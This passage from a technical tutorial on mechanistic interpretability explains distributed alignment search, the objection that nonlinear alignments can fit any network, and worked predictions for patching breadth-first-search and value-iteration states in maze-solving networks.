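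In these examples we knew the direction for each node. In a trained network the experimenter usually has to find it, and distributed alignment search does this by training. For a variable that takes up *k* dimensions of a *d*-dimensional vector, it learns a matrix **R** whose *k* rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The patched vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\,(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

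where **h**_b and **h**_s are the vectors from the base and source runs. Multiplying by **R** reads off the coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying by its transpose puts them back in place. The base vector's component in the subspace gives way to the source's, and everything perpendicular to the subspace stays as it was. If **R** has the single row **u**_R, the embedding of node R, the formula gives the edit that removed R, before rescaling.

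To find **R**, the experimenter freezes the network and starts from an arbitrary subspace. For many pairs of inputs, the experimenter uses the algorithm to compute the output that the interchange should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts **R** to bring the patched network's output closer to the computed one. The experimenter chooses the layer and the number of dimensions, and can try several of each.

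*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* measures this benefit on the pair-matching task from earlier. With eight of 16 dimensions assigned to each of two variables, the learned alignment reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while the best alignment with unrotated neurons reached 0.73. In the third layer, the learned alignment scored 0.50, which is chance. These scores are the best of three runs and were computed on the same data used to fit the subspace, so they are probably somewhat too high.

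In the same paper, a subspace in a version of BERT appeared to hold the relation between two words, such as whether "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second search inside that subspace found that it split almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.98, into parts that held the two words, so the network had stored the words that determine the relation rather than the relation itself. A search for a frontier could be misled in the same way. In a fixed maze, the start cell and the number of steps determine the frontier, so a subspace that holds only the start cell could pass every whole-array patch in that maze. Using source and base inputs with different walls would help to distinguish a stored frontier from a stored start cell.

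### One subspace for all cells

When a network has a vector for every cell, the experimenter can learn a separate subspace for each cell or one subspace shared by all of them. A one-dimensional subspace of a 32-channel vector has 31 adjustable numbers, so fitting 49 cells separately requires 1,519 of them, compared with 31 for a shared subspace.

If we fit each cell separately, each fit may find a direction that happens to move the output the right way at that cell, and together the fits could score well on a network with no frontier array. We can guard against this by fitting the shared subspace on 30 cells and testing it on the other 19. This also tests whether every slot uses the same code, which is what we mean by an array. A failure is less conclusive than a success, because cells at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours and may use a slightly different code. The test cells should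 therefore include both edge and interior cells, scored separately.

When one vector holds the whole set, different nodes need different directions rather than a shared subspace, but the same rule can be used to find each direction. The strictest rule uses the node's own embedding as its direction and needs no fitting. A looser one learns a single matrix that maps any node's embedding to its direction in the thought. For 768-dimensional vectors, that matrix has almost 590,000 entries and could easily memorise the nodes it was fitted on, so only its score on other nodes is good evidence that the rule works.

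### The objection that an alignment can fit anything

Distributed alignment search assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace. The definition of causal abstraction has no such requirement, and networks may store some variables in curved or otherwise nonlinear ways. An experimenter could therefore replace the rotation with any invertible function: transform the vector, swap some of the new coordinates, and transform back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test trivial. Given five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it:

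- The possible inputs are countable, as mazes and sentences are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place before the variables that depend on it.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

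The match covers every intervention whose values come from real inputs, including interchanges, so a network that works backwards from the goal would pass as one that searches forwards from the start. Roughly, each input produces a distinct activation, so an unrestricted alignment function can identify which inputs the experimenter has mixed. It can then in effect do the search itself, by mapping the mixture to an activation that produces the answer the forward search requires.

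This problem is familiar in philosophy. Geiger and colleagues cite the "triviality arguments" against early accounts of computation. Those accounts required only that some mapping exist between a physical system's states and a program's.

Since a function that exists may be impossible to learn from data, Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. On the pair-matching task, rotations did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in the first, but a nonlinear map built from a reversible neural network was nearly perfect in all three layers. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%.

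They then used Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Only the larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. The nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% even on randomly initialised models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because those models don't solve the task. The nonlinear maps failed with only one algorithm, which simply stores the first object in the pair-matching task. Its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, apparently because the nonlinear one was too small.

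### Limits, held-out tests and a fixed layout

The most direct reply is to limit the alignment, usually to rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps scored close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and that their scores tracked the model's ability at the task much more closely than those of nonlinear maps. They lean towards linear maps here but say they cannot formally justify the preference. A linear test will miss the frontier if the network stores it nonlinearly.

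Linear maps can be fooled too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe alignments that join two unrelated directions, one that records a feature of the input and another that pushes the output. Suppose a path-finding network has a number *m* that is 1 if E is on the frontier and −1 otherwise, and that nothing downstream reads. Another number *s* decides the answer: 3 steps if it is positive, 4 if it is negative. An invertible linear map can use the coordinates

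$$p = m, \qquad q = s - 2m$$

Let the base have *m* = −1 and *s* = −1, so that *q* = 1 and the answer is 4. We copy *p* = 1 from a source where E is on the frontier and keep *q*. Transforming back gives *m* = 1 and *s* = *q* + 2*m* = 3, so the answer becomes 3. The network appears to use E's frontier entry, but only the map connects *m* to *s*.

The 2026 paper finds a case like this in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates seemed to locate the carry, the 1 that passes from the units to the tens. Removing that two-dimensional plane from the model's activations lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. The plane could control the answer, but the model barely relied on it for addition. The experimenters treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, because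 models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The paper also proves, under stricter conditions, that plain rotations can produce such features.

Another reply to the 2025 theorem is to test the alignment on held-out inputs, since the theorem does not say that an alignment fitted on some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for fitting and a different set for testing, the nonlinear alignment failed. But the high scores on random networks also came from held-out examples, so it matters how much the test inputs differ from those used for fitting. New pairs of starts in familiar mazes may not be different enough. Tests on new mazes, new cells or longer routes would be harder to pass by memorising. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for deciding which mappings to accept.

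The experimenter can also fix the layout before looking at any results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention does not show where the network represents each variable. An alignment that assigns each variable its own block of the network specifies those locations. For a grid network, the claim might be that E's frontier entry is in E's own vector, in the same subspace as every other cell's. An alignment free to mix all 49 vectors could recognise the whole maze, but one confined to E's vector has much less information to use.

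These restrictions don't exclude every parasite, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every cell. If *m* and *s* occupy the same two channels everywhere, a map that joins them at the fitted cells will also join them at the test cells. Removing *m*'s channel would reveal the parasite, because the unpatched network would behave as before. Checking the rest of the state after the patch might also reveal it, because a parasite that pushes one number towards the right answer need not put the right cells on the next frontier.

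## What breadth-first search predicts when its frontier or visited set is patched

The update rule of breadth-first search determines which cells should join the frontier after a patch. A straight corridor is enough to work out most of the cases. It has seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, and each cell's neighbours are the cells on either side of it. The base search starts from cell 3 and the source search from cell 1:

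| Step | Base frontier | Base visited set | Source frontier | Source visited set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2–4 | 0, 2 | 0–2 |
| 2 | 1, 5 | 1–5 | 3 | 0–3 |
| 3 | 0, 6 | 0–6 | 4 | 0–4 |

The base search has then reached every cell, while the source search still has to add 5 and 6. We patch at step 2.

### Replacing one set or both

Suppose we copy only the source frontier, cell 3. Its neighbours are 2 and 4, and the base visited set already contains both. The next frontier is therefore empty, and the search stops without reaching 0 or 6.

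If we copy only the visited set, cells 1 and 5 stay on the frontier. Their neighbours are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the copied set rules out 0 and 2, so the next frontier is 4 and 6. Cell 5 lies between these two and is missing from the copied set, so the search adds it again at step 4 and then stops. If we copy both sets, the run continues exactly as the source run does.

| Patch at step 2 | Frontier at step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step that adds cell 6 |
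|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 6 | empty | empty | 3 |
| Frontier only | empty | empty | empty | never |
| Visited set only | 4, 6 | 5 | empty | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

As on the small grid, the answer alone can hide the effect of a patch. If the goal is cell 6, patching the visited set leaves the route length at 3. Moving the goal to cell 0 exposes the effect of that patch, but when both sets are patched, the answer then depends on how the program checks for the goal. The source search reached cell 0 before step 2, and no later frontier contains it, so a program that looks for the goal among new frontier cells would report no route, whereas one that checks the visited set at the end would report that the goal is reachable. Reading the frontier after every step is safer than relying on the answer.

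These outcomes can separate a network with two stored sets from one with a single joint state (the map with three values per cell from earlier). Copying the whole joint state always transfers both sets. An experimenter who takes it for the frontier will therefore see 4, then 5, then 6, where the two-set hypothesis predicts an empty frontier. (A patch that is too wide gives the same result in a network with two sets, because it picks up the visited set by accident. The experimenter should try narrower patches before settling on a joint state.)

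Both designs exist on paper. In the proof that one vector can carry both sets, Suleymanzade and colleagues give each set its own half of the vector. For a graph with *n* nodes, *f* holds *n* zeros and ones for the frontier, *u* holds another *n* for the visited set, and *A* is the table of edges:

$$g_{k+1} = \mathbf{1}[A^{\top} f_k > 0], \qquad f_{k+1} = g_{k+1} \odot (1 - u_k), \qquad u_{k+1} = u_k + f_{k+1}$$

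Here *g* marks the frontier's neighbours, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. For the corridor, the vector has 14 numbers, and overwriting either half produces the corresponding row of the table. Only a full visited mark blocks a cell in this construction. If we write 0.5 instead of 1 as cell 0's visited mark, cell 0 still joins the next frontier with an entry of 0.5, and the comparison with zero then treats it as a full member. A trained network could have its threshold anywhere, so the table's predictions apply to copied activations and not to scaled or averaged ones.

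*The Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a maze solver in which each cell's state encodes its membership of both the frontier and the visited set. A silent cell becomes active when a neighbour is active and its own trace of past activity is low. It then stays *refractory*, meaning it can't become active again for a while. Active cells are the frontier and refractory cells are those visited earlier, so copying a cell's whole state always transfers its membership of both sets.

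### States that no ordinary run reaches

In an ordinary run along the corridor, the visited cells form an unbroken stretch, with the frontier at one or both ends. Across every step of the runs from every start, until the frontier is empty, there are 28 different combinations of frontier and visited set. There would be 2¹⁴, or 16,384, if each set could contain any of the cells. Of the three patches above, only the one that copies both sets produces one of the 28.

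The other two states are a problem whether or not a network can cope with them, because programs that give the same results on every ordinary run can give different results from these states. This happens when we patch only the visited set. The program above marks cells as visited when they join the frontier, but another program might mark them, or mark them again, when it expands them. In an ordinary run this makes no difference. After the patch, however, the second program marks cell 5 before moving on, so it never adds cell 5 again.

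A third program has no full visited set. If every move can be reversed, as in a maze, the neighbours of a frontier cell can only be in the previous ring, the same ring or the next one. It is enough to remember the last two rings and exclude those. (On a directed graph this fails, because an edge can lead back to a much older ring.) Here the older record is the previous ring, which is 2 and 4 in the base and 0 and 2 in the source. If we copy that record and leave the frontier alone, the search turns round and runs back down the corridor:

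| Program | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks cells as they join the frontier | 4, 6 | 5 | empty | empty | empty |
| Also marks cells as it expands them | 4, 6 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Remembers only the last two rings | 4, 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three are reasonable meanings of "the network runs breadth-first search". An experimenter therefore has to specify the exact program before patching, or a network that follows one version will appear to fail when tested against another. Where the versions predict different results, patching can also show which one the network follows.

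### Patching a single cell

We return to the original program and the base at step 2, where cells 1 and 5 are on the frontier and cells 1 to 5 are visited. If we mark cell 0 as visited, the next frontier is cell 6 alone. The search never expands cell 0, and would never reach any cells to its left if the corridor continued that way.

If there is another route, a false visited mark causes a detour. The small grid from earlier, with a wall in the middle, is a loop of eight cells. In a search from A, the frontier after one step is B and D. If we now mark C as visited, the search can't continue past B and has to go round through F, G and H, so it reaches E at step 5 instead of step 3. H still joins the frontier at step 4, but only from G, while in the unpatched run it could join from E or G. If the program normally breaks that tie in favour of E, the false mark changes the first move on the path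 to H from B to D without changing the distance.

Removing a mark from the visited set has less effect on which cells the search reaches than adding one. If we unmark cell 4 in the corridor, the next frontier is 0, 4 and 6 instead of 0 and 6. All their neighbours are in the visited set, so the search stops, having reached the same cells as before. But most versions of breadth-first search also store a distance for each cell, or a *parent*, the cell from which the search reached it. If the program writes these whenever a cell joins the frontier, cell 4's distance changes from 1 to 3 and its parent from 3 to 5. Cell 5's parent is still 4, so a route traced back from cell 6 goes to 5, then 4, then back to 5, and never reaches the start.

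Unmarking cell 3 changes only its own mark. No frontier cell is next to it, so the search doesn't find it again. Removing cell 5 from the frontier while leaving it in the visited set is much more damaging. Cell 5 was the only way to cell 6, so the search can't reach 6, and the next frontier contains only cell 0.

### How far a change spreads and how long it lasts

A cell's next state depends on its own visited mark and on whether its neighbours are on the frontier. After *n* steps, the patched and unpatched runs can therefore differ only at cells reachable from a patched cell in at most *n* moves through open cells. If a patch at cell 1 changes cell 5 one step later, something is wrong with the hypothesis. The network may advance the search by several steps in each tick, or the copied activations may have carried more than cell 1's entry.

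A false visited mark is permanent in a full visited set, unlike a patched value in value iteration, so we can test whether a program keeps a full set by adding a mark early. If we mark cell 6 as visited in the base at step 1, two steps before the search would reach it, the cell should still be missing from the frontier at step 3. A program that stores only two rings will have lost the mark by then and will add cell 6 as usual. He and Wu's solver should fall between these cases because its traces decay, so a false trace would block a cell only if the front arrived soon enough.

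The frontier and visited set don't determine the first move on the route. Suppose the goal is cell 6 and we copy both sets at step 2 but keep the base search's parents. The search reaches cell 6 at step 5, so the step count implies a route of 5 moves. But tracing parents back from cell 6 leads through cells 5 and 4 to cell 3, where the base search began, which is a route of 3 moves. To get a consistent answer, we have to copy the parents too, which makes them a third variable in the hypothesis.

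He and Wu's solver shows the same dependence, but its search front starts at the goal, and the route follows the traces downhill from the start. Once the front has passed the start cell and its neighbours, stopping it elsewhere won't change the first move, but altering those cells' traces can. He and Wu report shortest paths in all 1,000 of their 30-by-30 test mazes. They wrote most of the rule by hand and did not patch the solver.

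### When the network rereads its input

Breadth-first search reads the start once and then works from its frontier and visited set. Many recurrent networks receive the whole maze at every step, so their input still includes the base maze's start and goal after a patch.

Suppose a network adds the start cell to both sets before each update if the visited set doesn't contain it. This makes no difference for the patch at step 2, since the source visited set already contains cell 3, the base's start. If we copy both sets at step 1 instead, the source search has reached only cells 0, 1 and 2. The network then adds cell 3, and the search reaches cell 6 at step 4. The unpatched base takes 3 steps and the source takes 5, so the result matches neither. It does match an algorithm that rereads the start in the same way, so the experimenter should use that algorithm for the prediction.

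Rereading the input can also erase a patch completely. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to mark the shortest path in mazes of 9 by 9 cells. Some of the networks received the maze again as input at every iteration. On 13 by 13 mazes, the researchers replaced a network's entire state with its state after 50 iterations on a different maze. The networks that reread their input returned to solving the original maze, with 97% or 100% accuracy depending on how they were trained, while those that did not reread it scored 0%.

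Bansal and colleagues did not run an algorithm alongside the swap, but we can work out what breadth-first search would do. After 50 iterations, the search of the other maze should be over, with an empty frontier and every reachable cell in the visited set. Even if the network put the original start back on the frontier, the search could advance only through cells that the other search had never reached, mostly the other maze's walls. The rereading networks recovered on nearly every maze, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent visited set. They also recovered when the state was replaced with zeros, but that doesn't count against breadth-first search, because clearing the state and rereading the start begins a new search.

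Some networks that reread their input cannot repair a wrong state. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) starts from incorrect states that networks had reached on mazes and Sudokus. A single update with a changed input, followed by 511 updates with the original, led to the solution on 6 of 16 mazes and none of the Sudokus.

A patch can also take effect before the model undoes it by rereading the input. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that apply the same block of layers in a loop and add the input again each time. Given a state machine's transition table and a list of 32 actions, the model had to give the state after the last action. The answer at position *k* in the list became correct at loop *k*, so the computation advanced one action per loop.

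Zhou and colleagues copied the vector at position 8 after loop 8 from a source run into a base run whose first eight actions were different, and compared the result with a simulator. In each of ten models, the patched run followed the source exactly from position 9 to position 32 in all 237 pairs where the swap should have made a difference, even though the base's own first eight actions stayed in the input. This is a true interchange intervention, though on a single state rather than a set of cells. Zhou and colleagues read each position at the loop that computed it, whereas Bansal and colleagues gave their networks many iterations to recover. This difference is another reason to check a search's next frontier right after the patch.

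An experimenter might try to protect a patch by writing it in again after every step. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar using each position's own vector from the same run. In models that normally kept their answers, freezing each vector as soon as its answer appeared cut accuracy on the last position from 100% to about 4%. Waiting two more loops before freezing restored it to 99.8%. They also tested a maze network released by Bansal and colleagues, freezing each pixel when its answer last changed. The network then solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved 28 when freezing was delayed by two iterations and all 32 when it was delayed by four. A held patch can therefore fail even if its content is right, so experimenters also need a control that holds the base run's own state in the same way.

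### When reach doubles at every layer

A search can also avoid moving one ring at a time. Suppose every node stores its *reachable set*, the nodes it can get to within *r* moves. If each node then merges the sets of all the nodes in its own set, the result covers 2*r* moves:

$$R_{2r}(u) = \bigcup_{v \in R_r(u)} R_r(v)$$

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer that does this. It runs depth-first search, which follows one path and backs up at dead ends, but before each move it checks whether a neighbouring node can reach the target within a fixed number of moves. The second layer collects each node's immediate neighbours, and every layer after that except the last doubles the range. With *k* layers, the model looks 1 + 2^(*k*−3) moves ahead, which is 5 for five layers and 33 for eight. They set these weights by hand, and the version whose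 training they analyse has only two layers and no doubling. (A trained transformer that seems to merge reachable sets comes up later.)

In the corridor, cell 3 can reach 2, 3 and 4 within one move. We take the source to be the same corridor with a wall at cell 4, so cell 3's set there is only 2 and 3, and we copy that set into the base. Two doublings later, the sets should be:

| Cell | Reachable set without the patch | With the patch |
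|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–4 | 0–3 |
| 1 | 0–5 | 0–3 |
| 2 | 0–6 | 0–3 |
| 3 | 0–6 | 0–3 |

Cells 4 to 6 don't change. After two layers, the patch has affected cell 0, which is three moves away. If each cell instead merged its set only with those of its immediate neighbours, the patch would change only cell 1's set after two layers and wouldn't reach cell 0.

Where the model stores these sets also affects what a patch does. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, every edge that leaves a node has its own copy of that node's set, so cell 3's set appears on the edges to 2 and to 4. The next layer adds the copies and distinguishes only zero from positive entries. Removing cell 4 from one copy would therefore have no effect on the other cells, because the second copy still contributes it, but adding a cell to one copy would be enough to include it in the combined set.

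Fast spread alone doesn't prove doubling, since a network might add three rings at every layer. The two differ in how far a patch can reach over successive layers. If each cell starts with its immediate neighbours, the patch can reach 1, then 3, then 7 moves away under doubling, compared with 3, 6 and 9 at three rings per layer. The corridor is too short to show the third distance from cell 3, so a test needs longer routes. The layer of the patch also matters, because once the sets cover 4 moves, a change can travel 4 moves in the next layer.

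## What value iteration predicts when its value map is patched

Value iteration recomputes every entry in the value map on each sweep, so a wrong value is usually corrected, whereas a false mark in a full visited set is permanent. The predicted effect of a patch therefore depends on how many sweeps remain. If enough remain, the final value map should be the same as it would have been without the patch.

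### How fast a patch fades

Compare a patched and an unpatched run on the same maze, and call the largest difference between their maps δ. In the next sweep, the score of each move is its reward plus γ times the entry of the cell where it leads. The rewards are the same in both runs, so no score differs by more than γδ, and neither does the best score at any cell. Repeating this for *m* sweeps gives

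$$\max_s |w_m(s) - v_m(s)| \le \gamma^m \max_s |w_0(s) - v_0(s)|$$

where *v* is the unpatched map and *w* the patched one. With γ at 0.9, at most 35% of the original difference is left after 10 sweeps and 12% after 20. An update with this property is a *contraction*. The map need not be finished when we patch it, because the bound compares two runs at the same sweep. And since each cell reads only its neighbours, a patch to one cell can reach only the cells within *m* moves.

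The actual effect can be smaller than the bound, and it depends on the direction of the patch. In the small grid with the wall in the middle, where stepping onto H earns 1, the finished map has 0.729 at A, 0.81 at B and 0.9 at C. If we add 1 to B's entry, then after one sweep A is too high by 0.9, which equals the bound, while B is already back at 0.81. After seven sweeps only A is still wrong, by 0.14 against a bound of 0.48, and the eighth sweep restores the whole map.

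If we lower B to 0 instead, one sweep corrects the whole map. A gets the same value by going through D, C's best move is to E anyway, and B's new value is computed from C. So a patch that sets a cell's value too high makes moving to that cell the best option for its neighbours, whereas one that sets it too low has no effect on a neighbour with an equally good move elsewhere.

### One patch that separates two algorithms

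Distances aren't discounted, so γ is 1 and the bound only rules out growth in the largest error. The map can still recover. In a corridor of cells 0 to 4 with the goal at cell 0, the true distances are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We copy in cell 3's entry from a source where cell 3 is the goal, so the patched entry is 0.

What happens next depends on a detail of the update. The plain version replaces each entry with one plus the smallest neighbouring entry. Another version does the same calculation but keeps the old entry if that is smaller:

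| Sweeps after the patch | Plain update | Keeping the smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 4 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |

The plain update repairs the map in four sweeps. The other version never does, and cell 3 remains a false second goal.

Both versions are used in routing, where each computer in a network estimates its own distance to a target. Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler (2025), in *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path*, call the plain one adaptive Bellman–Ford. It reaches the right distances in a finite number of steps from any starting values, while the version that keeps the smaller value fails if any starting value is too low.

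In an ordinary run, which starts with 0 at the goal and ∞ everywhere else, no entry is ever too low. Entries then never rise from one sweep to the next, so keeping the smaller value changes nothing and both versions produce the same map at every sweep. This patch distinguishes the two versions, which even a perfect probe of every cell at every sweep could not do.

The two versions settle at different values only if later sweeps run without the patch. If we write 0 into cell 3 again before every sweep, the plain update also settles at 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

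When every move has length 1, each cell at true distance *d* is correct after *d* sweeps of the plain update, as long as the patch contained no negative numbers and left the goal's entry at 0. The update adds 1 each time a value passes to a neighbour, so after *m* sweeps any value derived from the patched map has grown by *m* and can't be lower than a true distance of *m* or less. If the patch also overwrote the goal's entry, the first sweep has to restore the 0, and the repair can take one sweep longer.

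With unequal costs, the repair can take far longer. Suppose two cells lie about 10 from the goal but only 0.1 from each other, and we set both to 0. Each takes its new entry from the other, so both rise by 0.1 per sweep and need about 100 sweeps to recover. *Stability and Resilience of Distributed Information Spreading in Aggregate Computing* (2021) calls this the "slow rise in underestimates" and describes a modified update that speeds it up.

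The order of updates also matters. A program that uses each new entry immediately repairs the map in two sweeps if it updates the corridor from left to right, and in three if it goes from right to left. A change can cross several cells in one such sweep, so the limit of one cell per sweep no longer holds. Miller and colleagues allow each computer to read, update and send at different times, and prove that recovery still takes a bounded number of steps. The finished map is thus the same for every order, but the intermediate maps depend on the order, so a test of them needs the right one.

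### A value set too high

For the opposite case, the source is the same corridor with a wall at cell 2. Cell 3 then has no route to the goal, so its value is ∞, and we copy that value into the base. Under the plain update, the map becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, ∞ after one sweep, because cell 4's only neighbor is cell 3. The next sweep returns cell 4 to 4. The version that keeps the smaller value recovers in one sweep, since cell 4 keeps its old value of 4.

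Both versions recover from a patch that is too high, so such a patch distinguishes them only if we read cell 4 one sweep later. An experimenter who used only such patches and looked only at the final map would see no difference between the two algorithms.

### When the action changes

Most experiments observe what the agent does, and the action is a coarse readout of the map. The agent takes the move with the best score, so a patch changes its action only if it outweighs the gap between the best and the second-best move. Changing one neighbour's entry by δ shifts one score by γδ. If the patch changes many entries, one score may rise while the other falls, and together they can close a gap of up to 2γδ. Combined with the contraction bound, this means that a patch can't change the action after *m* further sweeps if the gap in the unpatched run is larger than

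$$2\gamma^{m+1}\delta$$

where δ is the size of the original patch.

In the corridor, cell 2 has neighbours at distances 1 and 3. If we copy in a 2 for cell 3, from a source with its goal at cell 1, the agent at cell 2 still moves left. The algorithm predicts this, but so does the hypothesis that the network has no value map, so the pair would count as a success without distinguishing the two. Copying in a 0 instead makes the agent move right, but only if it moves before the next sweep. After one sweep, cell 3 is back at 3 and the agent at cell 2 moves left again, although the full map needs three more sweeps to recover. In the version that keeps the smaller of the old and new values, the agent moves right however many sweeps we run first. It then goes back and forth between cell 3 and its neighbours and never reaches the goal.

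A patch's effect on a cell can also disappear and return. In the corridor, the error is at cells 2 and 4 after the first sweep, at cell 3 after the second, and at cell 4 again after the third. It alternates between even and odd cells because a cell's new entry does not depend on its old one. An experimenter who reads one cell after one sweep may therefore miss the effect, and should also read neighbouring cells or consecutive sweeps.

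A patch also takes time to affect the agent and weakens with distance. A change to a cell ten moves away needs nine sweeps to reach a cell next to the agent, and at a discount of 0.9 at most 39% of it can arrive. If fewer than nine sweeps remain when we patch, the agent moves before the change arrives, and if many more remain, the change may have faded by the time the agent moves. A null result from patching a single distant cell is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter has first run the patch through value iteration and found that it should change the action.

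### Copying the whole map from another maze

Suppose now that we replace the entire map. The base has its goal at cell 0 as before, and the source is the same corridor with its goal at cell 4. We copy in the source's finished map and let the base's plain update carry on:

| Sweeps after the patch | Map | Move from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | right, to the source's goal |
| 1 | 0, 3, 2, 1, 2 | right |
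| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 | left, to the base's goal |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | left |

At first the agent follows the source's value map. Each sweep still updates this map using the base maze, because the patch replaced only the value map. The first sweep resets the value at the base's goal to 0, and correct distances then spread outward from there by one cell per sweep.

Value iteration predicts that an agent *d* moves from the base's goal will head for it if at least *d* sweeps follow the patch, because by then its best neighbour has the correct value and no incorrect value is as good. If a network runs 20 sweeps and the agent is 8 moves from the goal, a patch after sweep 12 or earlier should not affect its move, but a later one can send it to the source's goal. An experimenter can test this by patching after each sweep in turn and checking when the agent's move switches, and whether that point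 shifts with the agent's distance. A network that kept the smaller of the old and new values at each sweep would end at 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and both goals would stay in the map permanently.

Later updates restore the effect of the base's walls in the same way, except where a wall cuts cells off from the goal. Suppose the base has a wall at cell 1 that cuts off cells 2, 3 and 4, so their values should be ∞. If we copy in the values 2, 3 and 4 from a source without the wall, the plain update changes them to 4, 3, 4, then 4, 5, 4, then 6, 5, 6. They keep growing but never reach ∞, so an agent in those cells would keep moving as if it could reach the goal. Miller and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every node has a path to a target. The problem doesn't arise with discounted rewards, because the copied values shrink towards 0.

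### A network with the map built in

To test these predictions on a network, we need to know where its value map is. Finding the map is a research question in most networks, including the grid-world networks and language-model agents discussed later. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) avoids the problem by building the map into the architecture.

Tamar and colleagues' network first converts an image of the maze into a reward map. A convolution then combines the rewards and current values around each cell into one score per action, and the largest score becomes the cell's new value. The network repeats this step *K* times with the same weights, each time using the rewards and the latest value map. Finally, it turns the scores at the agent's position into an action. Tamar and colleagues chose *K* in proportion to the size of the grid, so that information from the goal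 could reach every cell. In one set of experiments, *K* was 10 for grids of 8 by 8 cells and 20 for 16 by 16.

On new maps with random obstacles, the network reached the goal 99.6% of the time on 8-by-8 maps and 97% of the time on 28-by-28 maps. The success rate of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 97.9% to 74.2%. The learned reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The value map peaked at the goal, with slopes leading around the obstacles.

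Tamar and colleagues did not patch the map, but the design tells us what a patch would do. The value layer after iteration *k* lines up with the map after sweep *k*, so the experimenter has no alignment to search for. If the predictions come from the network's own reward map and weights, agreement is guaranteed, because that calculation is the network. An informative test would compare the patched network with value iteration on the actual maze, and there are at least three reasons why the two might differ:

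- Training can set the weights to anything, so the update need not be a contraction. Each sweep multiplies the largest difference by at most the sum of the absolute weights that an action places on the old values, taking the action with the largest sum. If that number is above 1, a patch could grow.
- The convolution covers a block of 3 by 3 cells and is identical everywhere. Walls lower the reward but don't block the convolution, so a patch may leak diagonally and through walls.
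- The map may be unfinished. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) points out that these networks need more iterations as the planning horizon grows. If the goal is too far away for its value to arrive within *K* iterations, the base's goal can't correct a patch near the agent.

The unpatched map can be wrong too. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, shows a maze where the value map of such a network has a false peak that traps the agent before it reaches the target. We would expect an agent to get stuck after a patch like the 0 at cell 3, so the experimenter has to check that it didn't already get stuck without the patch.

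### Why recovery alone is weak evidence

The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues had no built-in value map, but those that reread their input recovered from a swapped state, much as a plain value iteration update would. This similarity does not establish that they run value iteration.

But many procedures reach the same final state from any starting state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this *path independence*. To measure it, they ran a network on two inputs until it settled, swapped the two settled states, let it settle again, and took the cosine between each input's new state and its old one. A contraction is sure to pass this test, as is any other process that always settles to a single state for each input. Networks without such a guarantee often learned to be path independent, and those that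 did tended to solve harder problems when given more iterations. The test covers only the network's side of an interchange intervention, because it has no algorithm to predict the intermediate states after the swap.

Plain value iteration with a cost of 1 per move predicts that the swap adds at most one sweep, because a cell at distance *d* is right after *d* sweeps from a normal start and after no more than *d* + 1 from a swapped map. Bansal and colleagues report longer delays. For a 13 by 13 maze, their best type of network needed 22.1 iterations on average from a normal start and 28.8 after the swap. For a second type, the average rose from 23.5 to 33.9. These delays don't rule out value iteration, since one iteration of the network needn't be one sweep, and a learned map could contain negative numbers.

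*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) gives further evidence that recovering from a swap does not mean a network is running value iteration. It tested one network from each of these two groups. Both extended well to larger mazes, but they did worse when the start cell was allowed to have more neighbours, and extra iterations didn't help. Value iteration computes its map without using the start, so this change should not affect the map.

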